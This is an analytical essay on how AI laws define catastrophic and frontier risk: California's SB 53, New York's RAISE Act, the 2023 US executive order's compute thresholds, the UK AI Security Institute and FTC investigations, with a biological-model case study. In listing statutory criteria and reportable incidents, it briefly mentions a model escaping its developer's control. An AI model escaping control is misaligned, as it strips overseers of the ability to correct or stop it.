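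A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
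- escape the control of its developer or user

Human extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as this threshold requires. The threshold is also far below the Delphi study's example of a million deaths, so when two people agree that a model poses a "catastrophic" risk, one may be thinking of a bad train crash and the other of a global pandemic.

A low threshold makes sense because legislators want to hear about a model that helped to kill 60 people well before one helps to kill everyone, and a company can at least estimate the chance of 60 deaths. But the phrase "single incident" leaves out harm that builds up gradually, and the definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A government that used AI to make its own power permanent might change the law first and then stay within it at each step, so California's category would miss one of the main routes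 to Ord's unrecoverable dystopia.

Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law does not require developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

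New York's RAISE Act ended up very similar to California's law. An earlier version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the earlier text and adopted California's definitions, including the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations, 50 people and $500 million.

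*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the law's final signature to 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, and large developers must file a statement of who owns them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state is exempt.

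Illinois has since passed its own frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (November 2026) described a proposal to add independent audits in New York and possibly limit the computing power AI companies can use. Such a limit would move the state partway towards Aguirre's plan.

### The 2023 executive order and biological data

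President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the same main threshold before either state did. Until officials set a better one, companies had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

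The lower threshold could cover biological models, which are so much smaller than leading chatbots that a threshold set for chatbots would miss even the most capable of them. Officials did not have to decide whether a biological model was general, because the threshold depended on its training data. But compute was still a rough measure of danger, since a harmless model of plant proteins might have passed 10²³ operations while a smaller model trained on dangerous viruses stayed below it.

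As well as addressing catastrophic risks, the order encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring the companies they oversee to check their underwriting models for bias. President Trump rescinded the whole order, including its provisions on mortgages and viruses, on 20 January 2025.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the same problem when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold and no provision for specialised models. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future, but it was referring to foundation models. California's Department of Technology must recommend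 any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must keep the law aimed at foundation models at the frontier, so its review is unlikely to extend the law to specialised models.

### Public bodies without either category

Britain has no equivalent law, and its main public body for testing AI works by agreement with developers. When the government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to examine the full range of risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

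This is the clearest case of a public body dropping a present harm from its list. The government seems to have sorted concerns by whether they were matters of security. It did not simply replace the dropped harm with extinction, since fraud and child abuse are also present harms and the institute gained a new team to study criminal misuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change. If so, the announcement may have described existing priorities.

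The US Federal Trade Commission can investigate AI companies without defining a category of AI. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported the same month that the agency was relying on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

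Neither test depends on how many tasks a system can do or whether humanity would recover. In 2023 the agency used the same power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition software had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and barred it from using such software for surveillance for five years. One old statute has covered both a narrow system in a shop and the developers of the most capable general models. Its weakness is that it works best after something has gone wrong or somebody has made a false promise, and a company that openly admitted its model was dangerous would not be deceiving anyone.

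### A biological model and a chatbot under each law

Suppose a small company trains a model only on protein and genome sequences, using 10²⁴ operations. A company with several billion dollars in revenue trains a general chatbot using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Both models could usefully help someone make a dangerous virus.

| Law or body | Biological model | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose track | Probably outside, because it is not general-purpose | Inside, with presumed systemic risk |
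| EU, high-risk track | Outside, unless it becomes part of a regulated product such as a medical device | Inside only for listed uses, such as credit scoring |
| California and New York | Outside | Inside, with the fullest duties |
| 2023 executive order, while in force | Company had to report it | Company had to report it |
| UK institute | Can test it if the company agrees | Can test it if the company agrees |
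| Federal Trade Commission | Can act if the company deceives or unfairly injures consumers | Same |

The EU entry for the biological model is only probable because "significant generality" has no exact definition. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, as the usual sign of a general-purpose model, and this model can do neither. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. If the Commission took their view, the company would have ordinary documentation duties, but the model, at 10²⁴ operations, would still be below the threshold for presumed systemic risk.

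The biological model would not be a frontier model under the state laws even if the company used 10²⁷ operations to train it, because the company did not design it for generality of output. If a terrorist used the model to kill 10,000 people, the event would not meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which applies only to frontier models.

Lawmakers had some reason to accept this gap. The California legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and many biological tools come from universities, which would struggle with extensive compliance paperwork. The gap also matters less if general models can do the same biological work, since the law would then cover that ability in those models.

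The EU's code may also cover some specialised tools indirectly. A chatbot's provider must consider other software people may connect to its model, and the code lists access to tools as a source of systemic risk. If the chatbot could operate the biological model for a beginner, its provider would have to assess the combination. Neither track would cover an expert's direct use of the biological model.

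### Whether the categories direct scrutiny or follow it

Several concerns existed before they became legal categories. The EU added its chapter on general-purpose models after the original proposal, as language models became widely known. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted frameworks for catastrophic risk, and that the law would make their reporting consistent. New York then copied California's numbers. The Federal Trade Commission started asking about safety incidents without a new legal category.

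This history also makes the regulatory version of the distraction hypothesis harder to support. None of these governments is on record as trading a rule on bias for a rule on catastrophe. The European delay had other causes, and the American order dealt with both kinds of harm until a new president revoked it. The British announcement is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it favored security in general, not just protection against catastrophe. Lobbying and private bargaining leave few public traces, though, so an unannounced trade could easily be missing from the record.

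Once a category is in force, it affects which risks get attention. A provider that follows the EU code has to assess the four named risks for every model, and will probably hire people who know about viruses and cyberattacks. It has more freedom to decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model. How closely regulators check these decisions depends partly on whether they have enough staff to read the companies' reports. The chairs of the drafting group wanted 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act in total.

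The state laws will also affect what governments know. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents its officials have reviewed, and New York must do the same from January 2028. These summaries will cover stolen models, escapes from control and deaths, but not unfair loan decisions, which developers don't have to report as critical safety incidents. A legislator who used the summaries to decide what to regulate next could mistake the lack of reports about discrimination for evidence that general models rarely discriminate.
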